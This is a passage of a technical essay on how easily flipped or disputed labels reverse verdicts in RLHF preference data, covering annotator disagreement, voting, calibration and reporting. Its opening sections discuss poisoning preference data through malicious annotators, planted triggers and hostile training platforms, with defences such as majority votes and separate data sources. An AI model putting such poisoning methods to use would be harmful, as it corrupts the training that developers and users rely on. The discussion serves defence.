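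Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest taking the reward model's data and the language model's fine-tuning data from different sources. When they had a clean reward model rank the poisoned language model's answers, it seldom chose one containing the attacker's message until most of the answers did. They tested only the ranking and did not retrain the language model on the clean model's choices.

### Who could supply false labels

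The most direct way to poison the data is to work as an annotator. According to Kusaka and colleagues, the most realistic attacker is arguably a malicious annotator who can change only the labels. Rando and Tramèr describe the 5% that their attack required as likely impractical, but with a small workforce it could take only a few people. Wu and colleagues report that only 70 annotators labeled the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs in the open safety dataset they used, so four of them could corrupt nearly 6% of it.

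To plant a trigger, an attacker must also control some of the prompts. In Anthropic's dataset, the same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers. Giving these jobs to different people would make the attack harder.

Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many annotators and taking a majority vote on each question. If each question went to five annotators picked at random from the 70, the four malicious ones would form a majority on fewer than 0.1% of questions. They could still decide questions on which the honest annotators were split.

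People can also influence the data without being hired. Developers often train on public datasets, which may include comparisons from unknown contributors, and some may also train on feedback from users in a chat interface. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees for training on data that an attacker can keep adapting. It includes a test on a simple reward model, but that model learns from helpfulness scores, so the guarantees don't translate directly into flip counts. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a malicious training platform that could flip the labels on a chosen topic after a customer supplies clean data.

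None of these studies documents a case of someone poisoning a deployed model's preference data, and Wu and colleagues call practical exploitation an open research question. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful attack could leave accuracy on ordinary comparisons almost unchanged, and outsiders usually can't inspect the preference data for commercial models.

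## When the flipped label is someone's real preference

A malicious annotator who always chooses B and an honest one who always prefers B produce the same labels, so they have the same effect on the fitted scores. Interpreting a flip count therefore requires knowing why people's labels differ, because reversing a label could either correct false data or overrule someone's sincere preference.

### How often annotators agree

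Two people guessing at random would agree on half of two-way choices. Annotators usually agree more often, but the figures below come from different tasks and measures. *WebGPT* (2021), about a model that answers questions by searching the web, counts a neutral judgment as half an agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares Anthropic's researchers with the crowdworkers who labeled HH-RLHF. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, compares each annotator with the others who judged the same pair. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, gave its annotators a list of features to consider. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compares two experts on each MultiPref pair and treats a tie as a third possible answer.

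| Dataset | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Two labelers | 72% |
| Reddit summaries, from one model only | A labeler and a researcher | 77% |
| Reddit summaries, from one model only | Two researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Two labelers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Two labelers who did not | 77.3% |
| *WebGPT* | Two labelers | 73% |
| HH-RLHF | A crowdworker and a researcher | About 63% |
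| *HREF* | One annotator and the others | 67% |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | Annotators | 70% |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | Annotators | 86% |
| MultiPref | Two experts | 50% |

If two people agree on 73% of comparisons, then between 16% and 27% of labels go against the majority view on their comparison. The figure is 16% if people split 84 to 16 on every comparison, and 27% if they are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest.

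Those shares are three to five times the 5.1% of labels that must be flipped to reverse the 550 to 450 verdict, and thousands of times the share of votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena. The dissenting labels are already counted, so they don't put a verdict at risk the way new flips would. But a developer who "cleans" the data by reversing some of them is also flipping labels, and could easily decide a close verdict.

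### Why people disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagree. Annotators disagreed about the better answer on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and assigned one or more causes to each, including the following.

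| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer, which people can miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements don't look like mistakes, though the researchers inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask the annotators. A difference in length may explain why two people disagreed, but it doesn't show that either would make the same choice again.

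Some disagreement comes from slips and unclear criteria. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can expose a missed detail or settle what the question means, though it can also make people defer to each other. Anthropic let its crowdworkers use their own idea of "helpful", so some may have been answering different questions.

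People also disagree with themselves. In the three-day repeat test described earlier, they chose the same answer only 68% of the time. Pairs of InstructGPT labelers agreed more often than that, but the tasks were different and the repeat test allowed a neutral answer, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In *Aligning to Illusions*, annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences.

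A dataset with one anonymous label per person can't distinguish unstable choices from lasting differences between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this and shows which extra questions would help tell them apart. The table applies the paper's model to three populations that would all produce a 55 to 45 split.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier choice | Would say "no preference" |
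|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 55% of the time | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0% |
| 55% always choose A, 45% always choose B | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% always choose A, 90% don't mind and guess | 49.5% | 45% | 90% |

If A counts as +1 and B as −1, subtracting the third column from the second gives half the variance between people's average choices. Asking some people twice therefore measures lasting disagreement, and offering a "no preference" option shows who is guessing. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer. If they did, they would look more consistent than they are.

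The same 51 flips reverse the verdict in all three populations. In the second, the new verdict goes against the preferences of people with firm views, while in the third, most of the labels come from people who wouldn't care which answer won.

Some lasting differences between raters come from their traits and experiences. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. People who had seen more online toxicity gave higher ratings on average, and people with more education gave lower ones. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The remaining variation isn't necessarily error, since two people with similar backgrounds can still hold different views.

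### Counting people as well as labels

When each person supplies many labels, changing one annotator can have the same effect as flipping many labels. Suppose A and B are two language models, and 20 annotators give 50 labels each to produce the 550 to 450 result in A's favor. If two typical annotators had always chosen B, A would have lost about 55 wins and the tally would be 495 to 505. One annotator could at most produce a tie. Reversing the verdict therefore takes either 51 flipped labels or two annotators who always choose B, and those annotators need not be malicious.

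Real projects often rely on fewer people than this. The top five contractors supplied about half of the data for *WebGPT*. If five people had each given 100 of the 1,000 labels in the example, one of them could reverse the verdict by always choosing B. At one stage of Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. If 20 people had each given 40 of the labels in the example, three of them would have to always choose B to reverse the verdict.

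How the votes divide between people matters too. If 11 of the 20 annotators always choose A and nine always choose B, dropping three of A's supporters leaves B ahead by 450 to 400. If all 20 choose A 55% of the time, dropping any of them leaves A ahead.

The choice of annotators also adds more uncertainty than you would expect from the number of labels. If 55% of a large population always prefers A, a new random group of 20 people would favor B 25% of the time and tie 16% of the time. With 1,000 independent labels, as in the earlier calculation, B would come out ahead only 0.07% of the time.

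Jha tested the effect of hiring different people. Two crowdworkers and two experts had judged each MultiPref pair. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Those are probably the easier pairs, so the rate across all pairs may be higher.

Six language models nevertheless kept the same order under both groups' labels. This was partly luck, because the order changed in 28% of the resampled datasets. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points. Jha estimates that a change this large would reorder a leaderboard of ten evenly spaced models 86% of the time.

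A reward model learns from individual labels, so a stable ranking of six models doesn't show that the reward model's verdicts would stay the same. Many disagreements between experts and crowdworkers will cancel out if they involve unrelated features, but not if one group consistently prefers shorter answers, for example.

Many datasets don't let researchers count labels by person because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes, they don't reliably include annotator IDs. Jha couldn't use the public version of HelpSteer2 because it omits these IDs. Jha also couldn't use PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, because no two people rated the same item. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. Its median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

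### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Developers might hope to keep real disagreement and remove only unreliable annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts, though the details support a smaller figure.

They used Li and colleagues' harm ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, and split the annotators at the median level of inconsistency. They then simulated panels of five and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels of the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Panels of the less consistent half differed on 11. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, but only the 17 prompts show the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

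Even the 11.3% figure may not apply to ordinary preference data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, where small changes are most likely to reverse a majority. The comparison is also with the full group rather than a random half of it, so it doesn't show how many verdicts would change if people were selected without regard to consistency.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares the spread of a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, with the spread across random prompts. But prompts on the same theme differ in how harmful they are, so a careful person who rates mild requests differently from severe ones can look inconsistent.

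The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half makes the dataset stricter, whether or not the dataset becomes more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say that how such filtering affects reward models is still an open question. In the earlier summarization project, leaving out workers with low agreement rates did not improve the reward model.

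### What one reward does with a divided population

If the disagreement is real and stays in the data, a single reward still has to put the answers in one order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study this in *Distributional Preference Learning* as a problem of hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

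A Bradley–Terry fit provably still follows Borda count, the voting rule that ranks items by total wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and an independently fitted score for each answer, so it is only a guide to what a neural reward model will do.

Borda count can disagree with the majority. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. After 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the expected results are:

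| Answer | Wins | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 550 over B, 550 over C | 1,100 |
| B | 450 over A, 1,000 over C | 1,450 |
| C | 450 over A, 0 over B | 450 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the fitted reward ranks B first. Adding C reversed the earlier 550 to 450 verdict, even though no labels were flipped. Returning A to first place would require flipping 176 of B's wins over A, so a verdict can take many flips to change and still go against the majority.

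The result isn't necessarily bad, since nobody ranks B last, while 45% of people rank A last. But it gives A's supporters a reason to lie, a well-known problem with Borda count. If they falsely chose C over B in 351 comparisons, B's total would fall to 1,099 and A would come first.

A single reward can also fail to reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grants makes a response one unit less useful to each high-income user and ten units more useful to each low-income user. If 80% of users have high incomes, mentioning the grants has an average benefit of 1.2 units, but 80% of the labels go against it. No method can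 always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because they don't record the strength of a preference.

### What repeated labels buy

Collecting several labels per pair makes the majority's view easier to find, but each extra label helps only a little when opinion is divided. The table shows how often a majority vote of randomly chosen people would pick the less popular answer.

| Support in the population | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 25 labels | 101 labels |
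|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 10% | 3% | 1% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 60–40 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 55–45 | 45% | 43% | 41% | 31% | 16% |

Taking the majority of three labels removes most of the dissent when people split 90–10, but little of it when they split 60–40. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the majority choice of three labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. A simple model that assumes people, including the researchers, split 83–17 on every pair predicts 78% for three labelers. In that model, even an unlimited number of labels would reach only 83%, because the researchers disagree with each other. The project mostly used its labels to cover more comparisons rather than to label the same ones repeatedly.

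Replacing individual labels with majority labels also exaggerates the majority's lead. Suppose 60% of the population prefers A's style to B's, and three people compare an A-style answer with a B-style answer on each of 1,000 prompts. On average, A gets 1,800 of the 3,000 individual votes (60%) but wins the majority on 648 of the 1,000 prompts (64.8%).

A's lead is larger with majority labels but easier to overturn. With individual labels, reversing the lead takes 301 flips, or 10% of the votes. With majority labels, A must lose 149 prompts. A wins 432 prompts by two votes to one, so an adversary who can see all the votes needs only one flip per prompt, or 5% of the votes. Majority voting is still useful against annotators who can't choose their questions or see other people's answers.

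### Majority labels or the whole spread of views

A majority label makes sense when a question has a correct answer and people's errors are independent. It also gives a clear target to a developer who needs one policy for all users. But it doesn't show how much people disagreed. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work showing that majority voting can under-represent some demographic groups, and other work that treats the choice of voting rule as a decision about values.

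The alternative is to train on the spread of views. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that give each answer a mean score μ and a variance σ². The probability that A beats B is then

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two answers with the same gap in mean score can now have very different chances of winning. A second version spreads each answer's probability over a fixed set of possible scores.

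They tested both on HH-RLHF, which mixes comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The second version preferred it for 32%, but the rate fell to 13% when the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its score distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. Judging by the low end is a choice of values, because it lets strong objections outweigh broad approval.

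Recognizing contested pairs is harder. Zhang and colleagues compared models on how often they rated a random contested pair as more divisive than a random pair on which people agreed. Guessing would give 50%. On MultiPref, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 46% and a mean-and-variance model scored 62%, though both predicted preferences equally accurately. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 48% and 58%. A small score gap in an ordinary reward model is therefore not a reliable sign that people disagree.

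Developers can keep every label without treating each one as a considered view. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates a separate answer for each group of annotators while still discounting unreliable labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends models that account for individual raters when much of the variation lies between people. Both approaches require developers to keep individual labels with annotator IDs, because individual views can't be recovered from a majority label. Developers can still calculate a majority from the individual labels later.

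Asking the same people some questions again would also show which of their views last. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that in a project with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of the questions would add $250 to the $5,000 budget.

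## What a margin, a standard error and a flip count each say about a verdict

A 55 to 45 result and a 550 to 450 result have the same score gap, but reversing the first takes 6 flips and reversing the second takes 51. The larger sample also has the smaller standard error, so its result is more statistically significant as well as harder to reverse. For two items, a simple formula relates the flip count to statistical significance, but the two change differently as data is added.

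### Why significant verdicts can rest on a tiny share of labels

Suppose two equally good items, A and B, meet n times. Each comparison adds 1 to A's lead or subtracts 1, with equal probability, so the lead has a standard deviation of √n. If A finishes M wins ahead, its lead in standard errors is z = M/√n. Each flip reduces the lead by 2, so a tie takes M/2 flips. Replacing M with z√n gives

flips to tie = z√n / 2

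For a 550 to 450 split, z is 3.2 and the formula gives 50 flips. On a leaderboard with many models, the equivalent formula is the earlier estimate, gap / (standard error)², which equals z / (standard error). If the standard error is 0.02, closing a gap of two standard errors therefore takes at least 100 flips, to first order.

Researchers usually call a lead statistically significant when z reaches about 2. At that point the verdict rests on √n flips.

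| Comparisons | Result with z = 2 | Flips to tie | Share of labels | z if A wins 55% | Share of labels to tie if A wins 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 to 40 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 5,100 to 4,900 | 100 | 1% | 10 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 to 499,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 5% |

More data makes smaller leads significant, and flipping a smaller share of the labels can erase these leads. If A keeps winning 55% of the comparisons, more data raises z, but the share of labels that must be flipped to erase the lead stays at 5%.

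The three results with z = 2 are equally significant, but which is safest depends on what might be wrong with the data. An adversary who can flip 50 labels can reverse the first but not the others. One who can flip 1% of the labels can't reverse the first, can bring the second to a tie and can easily reverse the third.

A large flip count doesn't rule out luck either. In a million votes, chance alone produces an average lead of about 800. Reversing that lead takes about 400 flips, but the lead is only 0.8 standard errors.

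The same contrast applies to dropping data. Broderick and colleagues found that more data shrinks the standard error but doesn't remove the sensitivity to dropped points. If the influences follow a normal distribution, the change from dropping the most influential 1% of the data exceeds the half-width of a 95% confidence interval once the dataset has more than about 5,400 points.

Flipping a small share of votes can also overturn a finding of no significant difference. If a million votes split evenly, flipping 980 of them, or 0.1%, gives one item a significant lead. Broderick and colleagues show that, with enough data, dropping any fixed share can make a non-significant result significant. It is therefore safer to call two items tied because the lead is too small to matter, as Goibert and colleagues do with a threshold, than because a test found no significant difference.

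### What medicine has learned from counting flips

Medical researchers use a similar count called the fragility index. It is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a trial's result to gain or lose statistical significance. Losing significance takes fewer changes than reversing a verdict. The 550 to 450 result stops being significant after about 20 flips, while reversing it takes 51.

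One objection is that the index mostly repeats the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates* found a correlation of −0.86 between the two in 66 trials on premature babies. This is to be expected because the flip formula, like the p-value, depends on z. *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it* adds that the index became popular without adequate simulations to support it.

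The fragility index is a count of patients, so researchers can compare it with known problems in the data, which is hard to do with a p-value. In 42% of the trials on premature babies, the number of patients lost to follow-up exceeded the fragility index, so their missing outcomes could have changed the conclusion. Developers could likewise compare a flip count with the number of labels they have reason to doubt.

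Another objection is that the index depends on unusual cases. *Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated trial with 800 patients in which changing seven outcomes makes the result significant. All seven must come from the 15 control patients (1.9% of participants) who had the medical event under study. The paper proposes asking instead how large a group of patients must be before most groups of that size contain enough of the right outcomes to change the result.

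The same idea applies to verdicts. When A leads 550 to 450, an adversary would need to flip 51 of A's wins, and most random sets of 92 labels contain that many. In the earlier example of two groups joined by ten comparisons, K's lead over L has a flip count of two, but a random set would need about 650,000 of the 2.45 million labels for an even chance of containing two of K's six wins over L. An adversary who knows the data would find those labels easily, but someone who controlled random labels almost certainly wouldn't have them.

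### Intervals for Bradley–Terry scores

The usual 95% interval for a gap between two fitted scores is the gap plus or minus 1.96√R, where R is the effective resistance between the items. In the three-item example, A led B by 0.140 with a standard error of 0.168, so the interval runs from −0.19 to 0.47 and the data are compatible with either order.

The large-sample result behind this formula, from Han and colleagues, applies to pairs chosen before anyone sees the results. But readers of a leaderboard usually ask about whichever two models came out on top, and those models are likely to have had some luck that the ordinary interval doesn't account for. Fang and colleagues note that drawing conclusions about ranks is harder than estimating individual scores, and that the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap works well for ranks. This method uses random weights to simulate how far off all the scores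 could be at once.

Chatbot Arena uses the simpler ordinary bootstrap. An analyst samples votes with replacement until the sample is as large as the original dataset, refits the scores, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of a model's fitted scores form its interval. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

This rule requires a larger gap in scores to separate two models than a direct test of the gap does. If the scores have independent errors with the same standard error s, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9s, but a direct test is significant at 2.8s.

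Even so, dropping a few votes can change rankings based on these intervals, as on Chatbot Arena. On Search Arena, Huang and colleagues had to drop only 25 of 24,469 votes to add a model to the group in first place, but 61 to replace the model with the highest score. A model joins the group as soon as its interval overlaps the leader's, even if its score is still well below the leader's.

The bootstrap estimates how much the scores would vary if the platform drew another random sample of votes from the same source. To search for influential votes, an analyst keeps the sample fixed and looks for the most damaging change. A bootstrap interval therefore doesn't show whether someone planted votes or whether the voters differ from the people who will use the model, and a flip count doesn't show whether a lead is due to chance.

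Resampling individual votes also treats them as independent. In the earlier example, where 11 of 20 annotators always choose A and the other nine always choose B, this makes A's lead appear to be 3.2 standard errors. Resampling annotators instead would give the correct figure, about 0.45.

### Are a reward model's margins calibrated?

A reward model is calibrated if answers win as often as it predicts, so that those given a 70% chance of winning win 70% of the time. Researchers often measure expected calibration error by grouping similar predictions and averaging the difference between predicted and actual win rates across the groups.

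Recent results on calibration are mixed. *RewardUQ* (2026) trained reward models with four methods for estimating uncertainty and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Calibration error was below 10 percentage points for all four methods on the two model sizes it examined closely. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports errors of 26.7 points for a 32-billion-parameter baseline, and 10.6 and 5.2 points for two versions of a new reward model. Its figures come from sorting answers into bad, normal and good, so they aren't directly comparable with errors on pairs.

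An average error of 10 points would be too large for close verdicts. In our running example, the gap of 0.20 predicts a 55% win rate, only 5 points from an even split.

Developers can rescale the margins using fresh labels. *WildReward* (2026) fitted σ(a × gap + b) to half of a benchmark and found that the rescaled margins were well calibrated on the other half. The paper suggests sending pairs with small margins to a stronger model or a human expert.

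A reward model can be well calibrated on average and still make systematic errors. *CHARM* (2025) reports that reward models overvalue answers from some language models, relative to how those models do in human votes. The same gap between two scores can also mean different things on different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that the relationship between an answer's score and its rank varied by prompt.

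Calibration tests can't detect flips that affect the training and test labels equally. Suppose an adversary turns a 550 to 450 preference for A over B into 499 to 501 in both sets. A model that predicts a 49.9% win rate for A is then perfectly calibrated on the test data, but it wrongly ranks B above A.

### What retraining and ensembles add

Training several reward models on the same data shows how much their scores depend on chance in training. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten versions of a reward model's final layer on about 50,000 comparisons (*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, 2025). On each of four test sets, the ten scores for the same answer had an average variance of more than 4, which corresponds to a typical spread of about 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 2-point gap between two answers gives the higher-scoring one an 88% chance of being preferred.

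The gaps between preferred and rejected answers also varied, so the versions differed in more than their zero points. A large gap can vary a lot without changing sign, so this variation doesn't mean that many verdicts changed.

The experiment also tested only part of what retraining can change. All ten versions shared one underlying language model, which the researchers trained partway and then froze. With fixed features, the loss for a linear final layer is convex, so if the data determine all the weights, training every version to completion would give the same result. Much of the disagreement therefore probably came from different starting weights and stopping early. Retraining the whole network could produce different features, and this experiment couldn't measure their effect.

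An ensemble uses such disagreement to estimate uncertainty. It scores each answer by the average of its members' scores and sets an interval based on their spread. *RewardUQ* counts a verdict as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. None of the four methods it tested was always best. Starting from a model already trained as a reward model helped more than the choice of method, especially for methods that keep the underlying network fixed.

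One of the four methods, a Bayesian linear head, needs only one model. It estimates the variance of the gap between two answers as

vᵀH⁻¹v

where v is the difference between their features and H is the curvature matrix from the influence formula, plus a penalty term. To save computation, the *RewardUQ* researchers leave out the p(1 − p) weights in H, which makes the uncertainty too small before they rescale it.

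Two Bayesian methods also had the lowest calibration error of the five tested in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026). Those tests used simulated control tasks, so they are only weak evidence about language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes ensembles as needing too much computing power to use while a large language model is training, and proposes a single model that predicts an interval for each reward.

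None of these methods can detect corruption that all their training data share. Suppose an adversary flips 150 of A's wins, changing A's record against B from 550 wins and 450 losses to 400 wins and 600 losses. The fitted gap becomes −0.41 with a standard error of 0.065, so B appears to lead by more than six standard errors. Ten models trained on these labels would almost certainly all prefer B. Giving each model a different bootstrap sample wouldn't help, because every sample would contain about the same share of false labels.

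Training each member on different people's labels would be more informative. Suppose a developer divides the annotators into ten separate groups, trains one reward model on each group's labels with a fixed random seed, and takes a majority vote among the models. If eight prefer A, an adversary must change at least three models' verdicts to produce a tie. Each annotator affects only one model, so the adversary needs at least three malicious annotators. This lower bound is a certificate, but the method has the drawback that each model learns from only a tenth of the data.

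### When a reversed verdict changes behavior

Reversing a verdict matters in practice only if it changes what the language model writes. If RLHF fully optimises the reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy, the odds between two answers to the same prompt are

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Here π is the trained model's probability of giving an answer, π_ref is the reference model's, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The odds change smoothly with the gap, including when it crosses zero.

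Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, always picks the answer with the highest score, however small its lead.

To compare the two, suppose the reference model writes only A or B, with equal probability, and the reward model learns the gap from our running example. The table uses β = 0.1 and n = 16.

| A's wins flipped | Record | Reward gap | Chance of A after KL-regularised training | Chance of A with best-of-16 |
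|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 to 450 | 0.201 | 88% | 99.998% |
| 25 | 525 to 475 | 0.100 | 73% | 99.998% |
| 50 | 500 to 500 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 51 | 499 to 501 | −0.004 | 49% | 0.002% |
| 100 | 450 to 550 | −0.201 | 12% | 0.002% |

The training just described is called KL-regularised, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the distance from the reference model. Each flip reduces the odds of A by about 4%, so the first 25 flips change behavior substantially without reversing the verdict, while the 51st has little effect. With best-of-16, the first 49 flips have no effect, and the next two switch nearly every answer from A to B.

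A's chance also depends on the regularisation strength, β. With β = 1, the original gap would give A only a 55% chance, and 51 flips would lower it to just under 50%.

Some training methods rescale rewards, so the formula is only a rough guide. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward and usually divides by the standard deviation. In a group of two answers, that division gives a gap of 0.004 nearly the same effect on the training step as a gap of 4, so a verdict reversed by a tiny margin can matter more than the table indicates.

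Developers can make uncertain verdicts count for less. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces each score with a distribution and derives a single adjusted reward from it. Banerjee and colleagues instead strengthen the penalty for answers whose rewards are uncertain, which gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y) / (βσ²(y)))

where σ²(y) is the variance of the answer's reward. In a simulation with three possible answers, a policy that ignored the variance did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for one that used it.

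When the rewards come from comparisons, this formula's results depend on where zero is set, which the comparisons don't determine. Suppose β is 1 and two answers both have a reward of 1, with variances of 1 and 4. The formula raises the odds of the first answer by a factor of 2.1. Subtracting 1 from both rewards removes this preference, although both sets of rewards fit the comparisons equally well. Developers therefore need to choose the zero point carefully. The method's guarantee also assumes that errors in the reward average to zero, but errors caused by one-sided flips don't.

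### How to report a verdict

A useful report would give the following:

1. **The gap and the win rate it implies.** For a reward model, include its calibration error on fresh labels from a trusted source.
2. **An interval for the gap.** If people gave several labels each, resample people instead of labels. For a reward model, also state how many independently trained copies agree on the verdict.
3. **The smallest set of flips found to reverse the verdict.** Refit the model to confirm it, and give both the number and the share of labels. Unless the search was exhaustive, the true flip count may be lower.
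4. **Any certificate.** If a proof rules out 19 flips and a search finds 51 that work, the flip count is between 20 and 51.
5. **The number of annotators.** Include how many of them would have to change their answers to reverse the verdict.

The report should call the result a tie if the interval around the lead includes zero, if the lead is too small to matter, or if a plausible number of bad labels or unreliable annotators could reverse it. Developers should set these thresholds before seeing the results so they can't choose ones that favor the verdict they want.

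The next table applies this to two datasets with the same 550 to 450 record. In both, 20 annotators gave 50 labels each. The flip count for two items is exact, so it needs no separate certificate.

| | Every annotator chooses A about 55% of the time | 11 always choose A and 9 always choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Approximate 95% interval, resampling annotators | 0.08 to 0.33 | −0.70 to 1.20 |
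| Flips to reverse | 51 (5.1%) | 51 (5.1%) |
| Annotators who must switch to always choosing B | 2 | 2 |
| Report | A ahead, if at most one annotator is unreliable | Tie |
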